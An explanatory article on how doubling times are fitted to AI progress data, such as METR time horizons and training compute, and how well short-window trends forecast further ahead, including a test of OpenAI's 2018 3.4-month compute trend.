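# Do doubling times fitted to short stretches of AI progress hold over longer periods?

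## How a doubling time is calculated from AI data

A doubling time is the time a quantity takes to double if it grows at a constant percentage rate. Researchers, investors and forecasters use doubling times to describe how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. To calculate one, they fit an exponential curve to a year or two of data on, for example, the computing power used to train a model, the length of the tasks that models can complete, or the revenue of the companies that sell models. They then extend the curve past the last data point, which assumes that growth will continue at the same rate.

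Long-term growth depends heavily on the exact doubling time. Over three months, a quantity that doubles every seven months grows by about 35%, and one that doubles every four months grows by about 68%. Noisy measurements can easily hide that difference. Over two years, the first quantity grows about 11-fold and the second 64-fold.

### From data points to a doubling time

Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If *a* is the starting value and *T* the doubling time in months, the value after *t* months is

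y = a · 2^(t/T)

Putting 12 in place of *t* gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(12/T).

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |

To get *T* from data, analysts take logarithms, which turn the curve into a straight line:

ln y = ln a + (ln 2 / T) · t

Researchers fit a log-linear model by plotting the natural logarithm of each observation against its date and drawing the line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical distances (ordinary least squares). If the line has slope *b* per month, the doubling time in months is ln 2 / *b*, or about 0.693 divided by the slope. A slope of 0.099 gives a doubling time of seven months, and a slope of 0.173 gives four months. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues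 (2026) applied this method to a database of 298 AI-related series, from training compute to industrial robots.

Several of the best-known doubling times concern the time horizon, a measure from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do. METR times human experts on a set of software tasks and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures to estimate how the model's chance of success changes with the time a task takes the experts. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that estimated chance is 50%, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it is 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than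 people.

If every measurement in a series is too high by a factor of three, every logarithm is too high by the same amount, so the fitted line shifts up but its slope, and hence the doubling time, stays the same. A doubling time can therefore be steadier than the measurements behind it. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

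Long forecasts depend more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, gives an example. Going from a 39-minute horizon to a horizon of one working month takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the true starting horizon is half as long, the forecast date moves back by 0.6 years, whereas if the doubling time is twice as long, it moves back by 4.8 years.

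### Choices that move the answer

Calculating a doubling time requires judgment only in choosing the inputs, of which the start date matters most. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time for METR's task data of 196 days if the fitting window (the span of dates whose data go into the fit) starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. All three windows end with the same models. The doubling times correspond to growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

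Starting the fit later is right if growth has sped up, because older data would pull the estimate towards the earlier, slower pace. Otherwise, it discards useful data and makes the estimate noisier. A single year of data seldom shows whether growth has sped up. For 2024 alone, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put METR's doubling time at around 185 days. Kwa and colleagues got 143 days from 2024's models on their full task set, and about three months on a version without the shortest tasks. They judged the three-month figure too fragile to extrapolate, so they extended the period back to 2019 by writing dozens of new tasks that take a person a few seconds, which let them measure models as old as GPT-2.

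Forecasters still have to choose a window. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted what the record would be at the end of the year. The long-run doubling time implied somewhat less than 20 hours, while a four-month doubling time would have implied 40. The median forecast was 24 hours, which allowed slightly for the faster recent pace (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated the horizon of a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. By March the December forecast already looked low, although the estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, too wide for it to carry much weight on its own.

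The doubling time also depends on which models are counted. Most published fits use only record-setting models, meaning those that outscored every earlier model when they were released. This suits a question about the best AI available, because small or cheap models trail the leaders for reasons unrelated to how fast the best models improve. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), which uses workers' evaluations of AI output on labor-market tasks, likewise keeps only the best performers of each period and finds that the length of feasible tasks doubles every 2.7 months. The drawback is that a list of records can only go up. A model that got lucky on the test is included while an equally good but unlucky one is left out, so the points fit a rising line more closely than the underlying measurements would.

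Fitting only frontier models seems to have changed METR's doubling time very little. O'Neill and colleagues fitted all 32 models in a METR dataset that ran to November 2025, whether or not they set records, and got a doubling time of 6.8 months for the 80% time horizon. Kwa and colleagues, with 12 frontier models and an earlier end date, got 204 days, or 6.7 months.

Ordinary least squares gives every point equal weight, even though some points are often much less certain than others. On METR's first task set, the confidence interval for the original GPT-4 spanned a factor of about four, and the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned a factor of nearly twelve. Points at the two ends of the window have the most influence on the slope, so the newest and least certain measurements can affect it most. Weighted least squares reduces this problem by giving uncertain points less weight. Kwa and colleagues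 found that it made little difference to their trend, but they tested it before the models had outgrown most of the tasks.

A related problem is that model releases cluster in time. If companies release six models in one quarter and one in the next, the first quarter contributes six times as many data points to the fit. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI data, addresses this by also fitting daily series, in which each day takes the value of the best model so far or a value interpolated between one record and the next. This gives each day equal weight but adds no new information. If someone runs a standard regression on a thousand interpolated days as if they were independent observations, the confidence interval will be far too narrow.

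Finally, the analyst can allow a trend break, a date at which the fitted growth rate changes. A break adds at least two parameters, the date and the new slope. Extra parameters never make the fit to past data worse, so the analyst has to penalize them. Epoch AI uses the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and subtracts a penalty for each parameter, and accepts a break only if the score improves. Kwa and colleagues, who had 12 frontier models, used a straight line because they thought anything more elaborate would probably overfit.

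### What it is that doubles

A doubling time has a clear meaning for quantities that have a natural zero and no upper limit, such as revenue, training compute (the number of calculations used to train a model) and task length (measured in hours of human work). AI companies usually quote annualized revenue, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A two-hour task takes a person twice as long as a one-hour task, but it is not necessarily twice as hard.

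In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian re-estimated how the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI models rises with the time humans need to complete them. Difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on the chart. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth in the horizons, but they argue that the vertical axis is a statistical estimate, unlike a count of transistors, and that equal steps along it need not be equal steps in ability.

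The doubling time also depends on how steeply a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The more gradual the fall, the more a given improvement across all tasks increases the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Two analysts could therefore agree on how much models improve each month and still report different doubling times, because they fitted curves of different steepness. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* gives this caution about its own estimate of 2.7 months.

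Scores with a ceiling cannot keep doubling. A model that gets 40% of a benchmark's questions right can double its score only once, to 80%. An exponential curve fitted to such scores will eventually pass 100%, so forecasters of percentage scores use S-shaped curves.

Doubling has no meaning for indices. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, is Epoch AI's single scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. A statistical model estimates the ability of each AI system and the difficulty of each test together, but the resulting scale has no natural zero or unit, so someone has to choose them. For a similar mathematics index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to match the ECI. GPT-5 is 15% higher on that scale, but the same model would be 67% higher if Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50. Progress on an index is therefore measured in points per year, and a straight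 line is fitted to the index itself rather than its logarithm.

Even measuring progress in points per year assumes that a point represents the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI meets this condition. In Lewis's view, benchmarks and indices can rank models, but a one-unit step may be a small gain in real ability in one part of the scale and a huge gain in another. If that is right, ability may not be growing exponentially even when the measure is. The objection is much weaker for revenue or compute, where the measured quantity is itself what we want to know.

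### A good fit and a good forecast

Published trends usually come with an R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line. Kwa and colleagues report an R² of at least 0.96 for METR's trend, which is strong support for the exponential as a description of past progress.

Some of that number is just the length of the window. Imagine models that scatter around a seven-month trend by a typical factor of 1.4, with releases evenly spaced. Over six years the line climbs about ten doublings, the scatter is tiny by comparison, and R² comes out near 0.97. Over one year, with the same trend and the same scatter, it is about 0.5. R² is also a poor guide to how well the data pin down the doubling time. In the results of O'Neill and colleagues, the size of the smallest model that scores above 60% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test,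 has an R² of 0.96 on five data points; it halves every 3.3 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.5 to 5.1 months. Over two years that interval covers anything from a 26-fold to a 780-fold reduction. The parameter count of frontier models has an R² of only 0.66, but on 40 points, and its interval of 7.2 to 11.6 months is proportionally narrower. (Their filter also dropped every series with an R² below 0.5, so tidy fits were bound to predominate.)

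A high R² also doesn't rule out a curve that is about to flatten, because the early part of an S-curve looks very much like an exponential, as Kwa and colleagues themselves note. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) examines 15 of METR's record-setting models. An exponential fits them with an R² of 0.98, but the paper still disputes that their progress must be exponential.

An out-of-sample test is harder to pass because it compares a fitted curve with data that the analyst did not use to fit it. Epoch AI fits each candidate curve to the earliest part of a series and measures its errors on the later points. It then adds one more observation to the fit and repeats the process, judging the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after the fitted data. An overly flexible curve gains nothing on this test by fitting noise. However, the analyst chooses the candidate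 curves after seeing the whole series, an advantage that a forecast published before the data existed does not have.

The interval around a doubling time is another place where readers go wrong. A confidence interval for the slope gives the range of growth rates that are compatible with the data, if the straight line is the right model. It is not a range for where the next model will land. That takes a prediction interval, which for a new point at date t₀ is, on the logarithmic scale,

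fitted value ± k · s · √(1 + 1/n + (t₀ − m)² / S)

Here *s* is the typical scatter of points around the line, *n* is the number of points, *m* is their average date, *S* is the sum of their squared distances from that date, and *k* is a multiplier close to 2 for 95% coverage when there are many points. The last two terms under the root come from uncertainty about the line, and the final one grows as the forecast moves away from the data. The 1 represents the scatter of individual models, which more data doesn't reduce. If models typically sit half a doubling above or below the trend, even someone who knew the trend perfectly should expect the next model to fall anywhere between half and twice the trend value.

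Both kinds of interval cover only the sources of error included in their calculation. Kwa and colleagues give METR's doubling time as 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which they calculated by resampling the tasks and the models' attempts at them 10,000 times. The interval reflects chance in which tasks were in the set, but not the possibility that the growth rate changes. When they extrapolated the trend, they wrote that such changes, together with doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work, made up most of their uncertainty.

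## How far ahead a short window can forecast

An error in the fitted slope causes a forecast error that grows with the lead time, the time from the end of the fitting window to the forecast date. How far ahead a trend can usefully forecast therefore depends on how precisely the data determine its slope and on whether the slope stays the same.

### The error in the slope

Suppose that *n* models came out at dates t₁ to tₙ, and that yᵢ is the base-2 logarithm of each model's result, so that the slope of the line is in doublings per year. Least squares gives the slope

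b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄) · yᵢ / S, with S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average release date (the *m* of the prediction interval above). The slope is thus a weighted sum of the observations. Assume that each observation departs from the true trend by an independent random amount of typical size σ. The variance of a weighted sum of independent errors is the sum of their variances, each times its squared weight, which here comes to σ² · S / S², or σ²/S. The standard error of the slope is the square root:

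SE(b) = σ / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

Adding models increases the sum under the root, but spreading them over more time increases it far more, because the formula squares the distances. For a large number *n* of evenly spaced models in a window of *W* years, the sum is close to *nW*²/12. Doubling the window with the same number of models therefore halves the standard error, as does quadrupling the number of models in the same window. If models arrive at a steady rate, doubling the window also doubles their number, and the error falls by a factor of about 2.8.

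Two invented examples show the size of the effect. In both, σ is half a doubling, so a typical model is about 40% above the trend or 30% below it.

In the one-year example, six models come out at even intervals, and the fitted slope is four doublings a year, a doubling time of three months. The squared distances of the release dates from their mean sum to 0.70, so the standard error is 0.5/√0.70, or 0.60 doublings a year. With only six points to estimate the scatter from, a 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.78 instead of the usual 2. The slope is therefore 4 ± 1.7 doublings a year, and the doubling time could be from 2.1 to 5.1 months. Over two years, growth could then be anywhere from roughly 26-fold to 2,500-fold.

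In the six-year example, twelve models come out at even intervals, with a doubling time of seven months, or 1.71 doublings a year. The sum of squared distances is 42.5, sixty times the earlier figure, with only twice as many models. The slope is 1.71 ± 0.17 doublings a year, which puts the doubling time between 6.4 and 7.8 months and growth over two years between 8.5-fold and 14-fold. If all twelve models had come out within a single year, the slope would still have been uncertain by about one doubling a year.

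### The error in the extended line

The height of the line is uncertain as well as its slope. At a date t₀, the standard error of the fitted line is

σ · √(1/n + (t₀ − t̄)² / S)

This is the formula for the prediction interval without the 1, which accounts for the scatter of the next model. Distance is measured from the middle of the window, so a forecast one year past the end of a one-year window is a year and a half from that midpoint. The table gives the factor by which the line could be too high or too low at the edge of its 95% interval.

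| Lead time | One-year example | Six-year example |
|---|---|---|
| None (last model's date) | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 year | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| 2 years | 18 | 1.9 |

At two years, the one-year fit could be wrong by a factor of 18. The range for growth alone is 26-fold to 2,500-fold, a factor of 10 either side of the central 256-fold. The forecast error is larger because a line that is too steep is usually already too high on the day the forecast begins.

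### When the growth rate changes

Both intervals assume that the growth rate was constant throughout the window and will stay constant afterwards. If it wasn't, the long window's narrow interval can be badly misleading.

If growth in the six-year example speeds up at the start of the final year, from a doubling every seven months to one every four, the fit to all twelve models gives a doubling time of about 6.5 months. That is within the range from the unchanged example. The newest model is about three-quarters of a doubling above the new line, which is unremarkable when a typical deviation is half a doubling. A forecaster would therefore have little reason to suspect that the trend had changed. Extending the line would give 13-fold growth over the next two years, whereas growth at the new rate would be 64-fold.

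Fitting only the final year would avoid the old data, but that year contains just two models. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the scatter can't be estimated. The short window's growth rate is current but too imprecise to extend very far. Using the long window makes the estimate more precise, but the result is an average that can be out of date. The choice between them depends on how often growth rates in the field change, so statistics alone doesn't settle it.

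### Shocks that last

A fitted line also treats each deviation from the trend as temporary. If one model is half a doubling above the line, the next is still expected to be on it. This assumption is reasonable for measurement noise but poor for gains from a better training method, which later models inherit.

The usual alternative is a random walk with drift. Each period's value (still in logarithms) is the previous value plus a constant drift μ plus a random shock:

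y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + shock

Each shock has variance K² and shifts every later value, so the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the drift as the average of the last *m* changes. The intermediate values cancel, so this average is the latest value minus the value *m* periods earlier, all divided by *m*. The forecast for τ periods ahead is the latest value plus τ times this estimate.

There are two sources of error. The estimated drift has variance K²/m, and the forecaster multiplies the drift by τ, which contributes K²τ²/m. The τ shocks still to come contribute K² each. Together,

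forecast variance = K² · (τ + τ²/m)

The first term would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The second term comes from estimating the drift, and it becomes larger than the first once the lead time is longer than the window. The typical error grows with the square root of the lead time up to about that point, and well beyond it the error grows almost in direct proportion to the lead time.

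If progress follows a random walk, more measurements inside the same window don't improve the estimate of the drift, or long-run rate, because it depends only on the first and last values. Monthly data only give a better idea of how big the shocks are. Random-walk forecasts are also less certain than those from a fitted line. In the one-year example, if the half-doubling deviations are temporary, the typical error for a model released two years after the window is 1.6 doublings, a factor of three. If each step between models instead brings a lasting shock of that size, the typical error is 2.7 doublings, a factor of nearly seven.

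### A test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the random walk on historical costs. They began with 66 technologies, mostly chemicals but also computer hardware, energy, consumer goods, DNA sequencing and a few foods, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For each one they picked a past year, estimated the drift from the six years of data up to then (five yearly changes), and forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors from technologies whose costs fluctuate by different amounts.

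The errors grew with lead time much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the average squared error was about double what the simple model allows. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to correlation between successive changes, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. When they added correlated shocks to the model, it matched the errors at nearly all lead times, but they had chosen the strength of the correlation to fit those same errors.

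They also varied the window, and the results are the best evidence here for preferring long ones. As the window lengthened from four yearly changes to 16, the longest they could test on a reasonable number of technologies, the forecast errors shrank about as much as they would if each technology improved at a constant rate. The data did contain trend breaks, but they weren't frequent or large enough for discarding old data to improve the forecasts.

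Farmer and Lafond used each full series, including the years they then forecast, to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster at the time could not have known to leave out nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. DNA sequencing improved fastest of the 53 technologies, and its cost halved about every ten months, which is slower than most of the AI trends in this field. Volatility rose almost in step with the speed of improvement, so if AI follows the same pattern, forecasts of AI progress should have larger errors than those for solar panels or polyester.

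Even the solar panel forecast covered a wide range of prices. With 33 years of data and prices falling by about 10% a year, Farmer and Lafond still estimated a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

Experience curves relate a technology's cost to the total quantity produced so far, which may be closer to the cause of progress than time is. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts from experience curves with extrapolations over time and found that in the vast majority of cases their errors had the same sign and a similar size. Agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence that either forecast is right.

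### An S-curve looks exponential at first

Random shocks are at least as likely to speed progress up as to slow it down. A ceiling only slows it. The standard model of growth towards a ceiling is the logistic curve, the usual S-curve:

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − c)))

Here *L* is the ceiling, *c* is the date at which the curve reaches half of it, and *r* is the initial growth rate. The quantity grows at a rate of r · (1 − y/L), so growth is 99% as fast as a pure exponential at 1% of the ceiling and still 90% as fast at 10%.

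A slowdown caused by a ceiling is hard to detect early. If a quantity starts out doubling every four months, its doubling time will have lengthened to only 4.4 months when it reaches a tenth of its ceiling. The one-year example could not distinguish a doubling time of two months from one of five, so it could not reveal this change. Yet the quantity has at most 3.3 doublings left, and an exponential forecast would pass the ceiling in just over a year. Slowing is even harder to detect further from the ceiling. Current growth rates differ by less than 1% between a ceiling 100 times the present value and one 1,000 times the present value.

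Fitting an S-curve to an early series can give a good estimate of how fast something is growing now, but almost no information about where it will stop. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports logistic fits to data from different stages of growth. Early and middle data gave an extremely wide confidence region when the fit had to estimate the ceiling. For the growth rate and starting size, the same early data did better than an equal number of points spread over the whole curve.

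*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) adds that the logistic formula can make an estimate of the ceiling look more certain than it is. A logistic curve has only three parameters and a fixed shape, so precise enough early data determine the rest of the curve, but real growth may not follow that shape. In the paper's example, all the early data on the adoption of a new technology come from enthusiasts. If the wider public behaves differently, those data contain no information about the midpoint or the final level, and a narrow uncertainty interval from the logistic fit is spurious.

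S-curve fits also tend to put the plateau too early and too low. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, they put it as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and noisier data make this worse. A fitted S-curve that predicts an imminent plateau is therefore poor evidence that one is coming. The review describes a study that fitted S-curves to 35,000 simulated, noisy series and tabulated the uncertainty in each parameter by how much of the curve the data covered. It also mentions a stricter view, that no estimate of the ceiling should be trusted until the curve has passed its midpoint and absolute growth has begun to slow.

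This is why analysts can fit both exponentials and S-curves to METR's time horizons and disagree about which is right. Epoch AI fits eight candidate curves to each series it studies, but even the slowest assumes a constant rate of progress. Comparing them can therefore show whether progress has sped up, but not whether it is nearing a limit.

### Two rules of caution

Forecasters often damp the trend as a precaution. They multiply the growth expected in each successive period by a factor slightly below one, so that the forecast levels off gradually without a preset ceiling. Damping has a good record in business forecasting, where growth does slow in many series. The case for it is weaker for technology costs. Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in their undamped forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Progress was slightly slower than forecast at longer lead times, so a little damping might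 have helped.

When a steep trend is damped, the forecast depends heavily on the damping factor. At a constant one doubling per quarter, growth over two years is 256-fold. If each quarter instead brings 95% as many doublings as the one before, the total falls to 84-fold, and at 90% it falls to 35-fold. A year of data can't distinguish these cases. Damping will also make the forecast worse if growth is speeding up.

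Another precaution is never to forecast further ahead than the length of the window. The random walk model gives this some support, because uncertainty about the drift begins to outweigh uncertainty from future shocks once the lead time equals the window's length. But the change is gradual, and when Farmer and Lafond forecast up to 20 years ahead from six years of data, the errors kept growing along the predicted curve. A forecast beyond the window's length can still reflect the uncertainty accurately if its interval is wide enough.

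Keeping within the rule also guarantees less than it seems to. Extending the one-year example by one year gives a forecast of 16-fold growth, and the line could be wrong by a factor of about six. Extending the six-year example by six years gives growth of about 1,250-fold, and the line could be wrong by a factor of three. Both obey the rule, but the one-year forecast is far worse in relation to the growth it predicts. (These figures again assume a constant growth rate, which is a much bigger assumption over six years than over one.)

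There is little evidence on how well either rule works for AI, because few forecasts can be checked yet. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### A doubling every month

Epoch AI published an unusually short doubling time in October 2026. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, and values that use at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers. The estimate comes from fits with a trend break, so it describes only the most recent stretch of growth.

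A quantity that doubles every month grows 4,096-fold in a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. If that figure doubled every month, it would reach about $2.5 million a day a year later, or $900 million a year for one researcher. About 45 such researchers would match Anthropic's entire spending on computing in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at close to $40 billion on an annual basis. The same source reports that OpenAI's spending on computing is growing threefold a year. If coding agents accounted for even a tenth of a percent of that spending at the start of the year, their use would exceed OpenAI's entire computing budget by the end, unless they became far cheaper to run.

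Nobody at Epoch AI forecast this, and the monthly doubling may accurately describe the period it covers. It extends badly because usage grew unevenly. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily usage rose from about $50 in April to $150 in June, stayed between $150 and $165 into July, and then climbed to roughly $600 by late August. Usage doubled about every six weeks over the whole period, but a fit to only June and early July would show almost no growth, and a fit to only the final month would show a doubling about every two weeks.

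Willison guesses that the late climb began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, it was the kind of shock a random walk allows for. A better model can raise usage permanently without making it grow faster afterward, and a growth rate fitted to the weeks around the model's arrival would then reflect a single jump rather than continuing growth.

Later figures suggest that growth has already slowed. In mid-August, OpenAI's 90th-percentile researchers were using more than $7,000 a day. Monthly doubling would have taken them to about $40,000 by the end of October and $56,000 by mid-November. On November 21, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day. The two figures may not cover the same group, but if the later one is for the 90th percentile or above, usage at the 90th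 percentile grew at most about 3.3-fold, well short of doubling every month.

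## Training compute: OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time of 2018

OpenAI published a doubling time for training compute in May 2018, so more than eight years of later data now exist to test it. Compute is an input to AI capability, not a measure of it, since better algorithms can improve a model without extra compute.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. In total, it had grown more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's law, would have produced sevenfold growth.

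OpenAI's sample had only 15 systems, running from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. OpenAI chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and were published in enough detail to estimate how much. Where possible, it counted the operations needed for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed. For AlexNet the two methods agreed to within 10%. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, which is ample precision for a series that grew 300,000-fold.

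OpenAI gave reasons why the trend could continue, including new AI chips, better ways of using many chips at once and companies' ability to buy far more hardware, and thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would end soon. But it did not forecast that the trend would last, and wrote that "past trends are not sufficient to predict how long the trend will continue". The projection below therefore tests the fitted curve, not a prediction by OpenAI.

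### The curve extended to 2026

By OpenAI's figures, training AlphaGo Zero, from October 2017, took roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations. The table extends a 3.4-month doubling from that point and compares the results with the training compute of leading models of later years. The figure for GPT-3 comes from Epoch AI, and the other two from Bhatia (2026), *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale*.

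| Date | Extended curve (operations) | Leading model (operations) | Curve too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | GPT-3: 3 × 10²³ | 380-fold |
| Mid-2022 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | GPT-3.5: 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 5,800-fold |
| Mid-2026 | 2.7 × 10³² | GPT-6 Astra: nearly 10²⁷ | 270,000-fold |

Companies disclose little about their training runs, and some may have trained larger models than these, but no secret run could close a gap of that size. The largest data center of late 2025 could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs a month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). At that rate, it would need about 50,000 years to complete the training run that a 3.4-month doubling time projects for 2026.

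Nearly half of the curve's 2026 error, measured on a logarithmic scale, had already built up by mid-2020, because the largest training runs had almost stopped growing. Lyzhov (2021) added seven later models to OpenAI's data and found that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. A rule against forecasting further ahead than the length of the data window would have allowed the 2022 projection, since OpenAI's window covered about five years.

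The 2026 projection is also sensitive to small differences in the doubling time. OpenAI first published the figure as 3.5 months, in the version that AI Impacts quotes. Using 3.5 instead of 3.4 would cut the projection almost in half.

### Slower growth or different models?

Later estimates used larger samples and longer windows. Heim (*Transformative AI and Compute*, 2021) estimated a doubling time of 6.2 months from 45 systems. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, 2022) collected 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for those since 2012. Epoch AI, where some of the same researchers now work, has since updated the analysis, and its latest estimate, in *Trends in AI* (2026), is 5.2 months for frontier language models, or fivefold growth a year.

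| Source | Models | Window | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 selected systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months |
| Heim | 45 systems | 2012–mid-2021 | 6.2 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 91 milestone systems | 2012–early 2022 | 5.7 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale systems | late 2015–early 2022 | 9.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at each date | 2010–May 2024 | 5.0 months |
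| Epoch AI | Five largest language models at each date | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues refitted the trend over OpenAI's period, using 31 systems instead of 15, to find out why their estimate differed from OpenAI's. They got a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. The larger sample therefore explains very little of the difference, most of which must come from data after 2017.

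For the 62 systems after that window, the doubling time was 4.5 months. A single fit to both periods gives 5.7 months, slower than either period alone, because the first fitted line ends near 10²¹ operations and the second starts near 5 × 10¹⁹. Typical training runs did not suddenly shrink twentyfold. The points scatter so widely (R² is 0.48 in the first period and 0.36 in the second) that neither slope is well determined, so the change from 3.7 to 4.5 months is poor evidence of a slowdown.

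Growth slowed only among large-scale systems, those with exceptional compute for their date. Their doubling time rose from 3.0 months before the end of 2017 to 8.7 months afterwards, and the two 95% intervals don't overlap. Among ordinary systems, the doubling time was 4.5 months before and 4.2 months after. OpenAI had set out to describe the largest runs, so the large-scale figures are the relevant ones.

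The apparent slowdown depends heavily on two systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used far more compute than anything before them. They fall at the end of the first period and just before most of the second, so they make the early trend look steeper and the later one flatter. When Sevilla and colleagues left both out and looked only at record-setting models, the doubling time barely changed, from 7.2 months for 2009–2016 to 7.5 months for 2016–2022. But those fits use only seven and nine models, respectively, and Sevilla and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from record-setting models.

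Epoch AI has better evidence. It uses three times as much data and defines the frontier as the ten largest models at each date, which gives a single unusually large project less weight. Growth slowed around 2018 even if the two AlphaGo systems are excluded, to 4.2-fold a year. Including them lowers the later rate to 3.3-fold. Epoch AI warns that the date and the rates depend on such choices.

By OpenAI's figures, training compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet and Google's translation system of September 2016, so AlphaGo alone did not make OpenAI's fit steep. The compute figure for the translation system is a rough guess, but an error of a factor of three would change the doubling time by less than half a month.

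OpenAI's fit gives 3.5 doublings per year. Epoch AI's top ten give 2.8 when the data stop in June 2020, and 2.1 after 2018. On these figures, about half of the fall from 3.5 to 2.1 comes from switching to the top ten and half from slower growth. The slowdown's real share is probably more than half, because the data up to June 2020 already include two of the slower years.

### How the revised trend has done

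Epoch AI recommended in 2024 that forecasters use growth in training compute of four- to fivefold a year as a baseline. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10²⁵. This is a weak test because the analysts already had the GPT-4 estimate when they recommended the rate. With only the data available when GPT-3 came out, they would have found frontier growth of 6.9-fold a year, and their projection for the end of 2023 would have been about six times too high.

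Models released since then allow a fairer test. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest model in the 2024 analysis, was released in December 2023 and used about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from there implies 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. For mid-2026 the same rates imply 1.6 to 2.8 × 10²⁷, roughly two or three times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. The projection is again too high, but the error is small for a period of two and a half years.

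### The limits

Critics first questioned whether the trend was affordable. OpenAI estimated that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars and that the world's hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. It concluded that absolute limits were far away, but at the growth rate it had measured, the hardware for a single run would cost $1 trillion by early 2024. This calculation starts from $5 million and assumes that compute grows 11.5-fold a year while each dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, so costs grow about 8.6-fold a year. Within two months of OpenAI's analysis, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, questioned how long anyone could afford such growth. Lohn and Musser (2022) extrapolated the cost of a 3.4-month doubling, judged it unsustainable and thought that a slowdown might already have begun.

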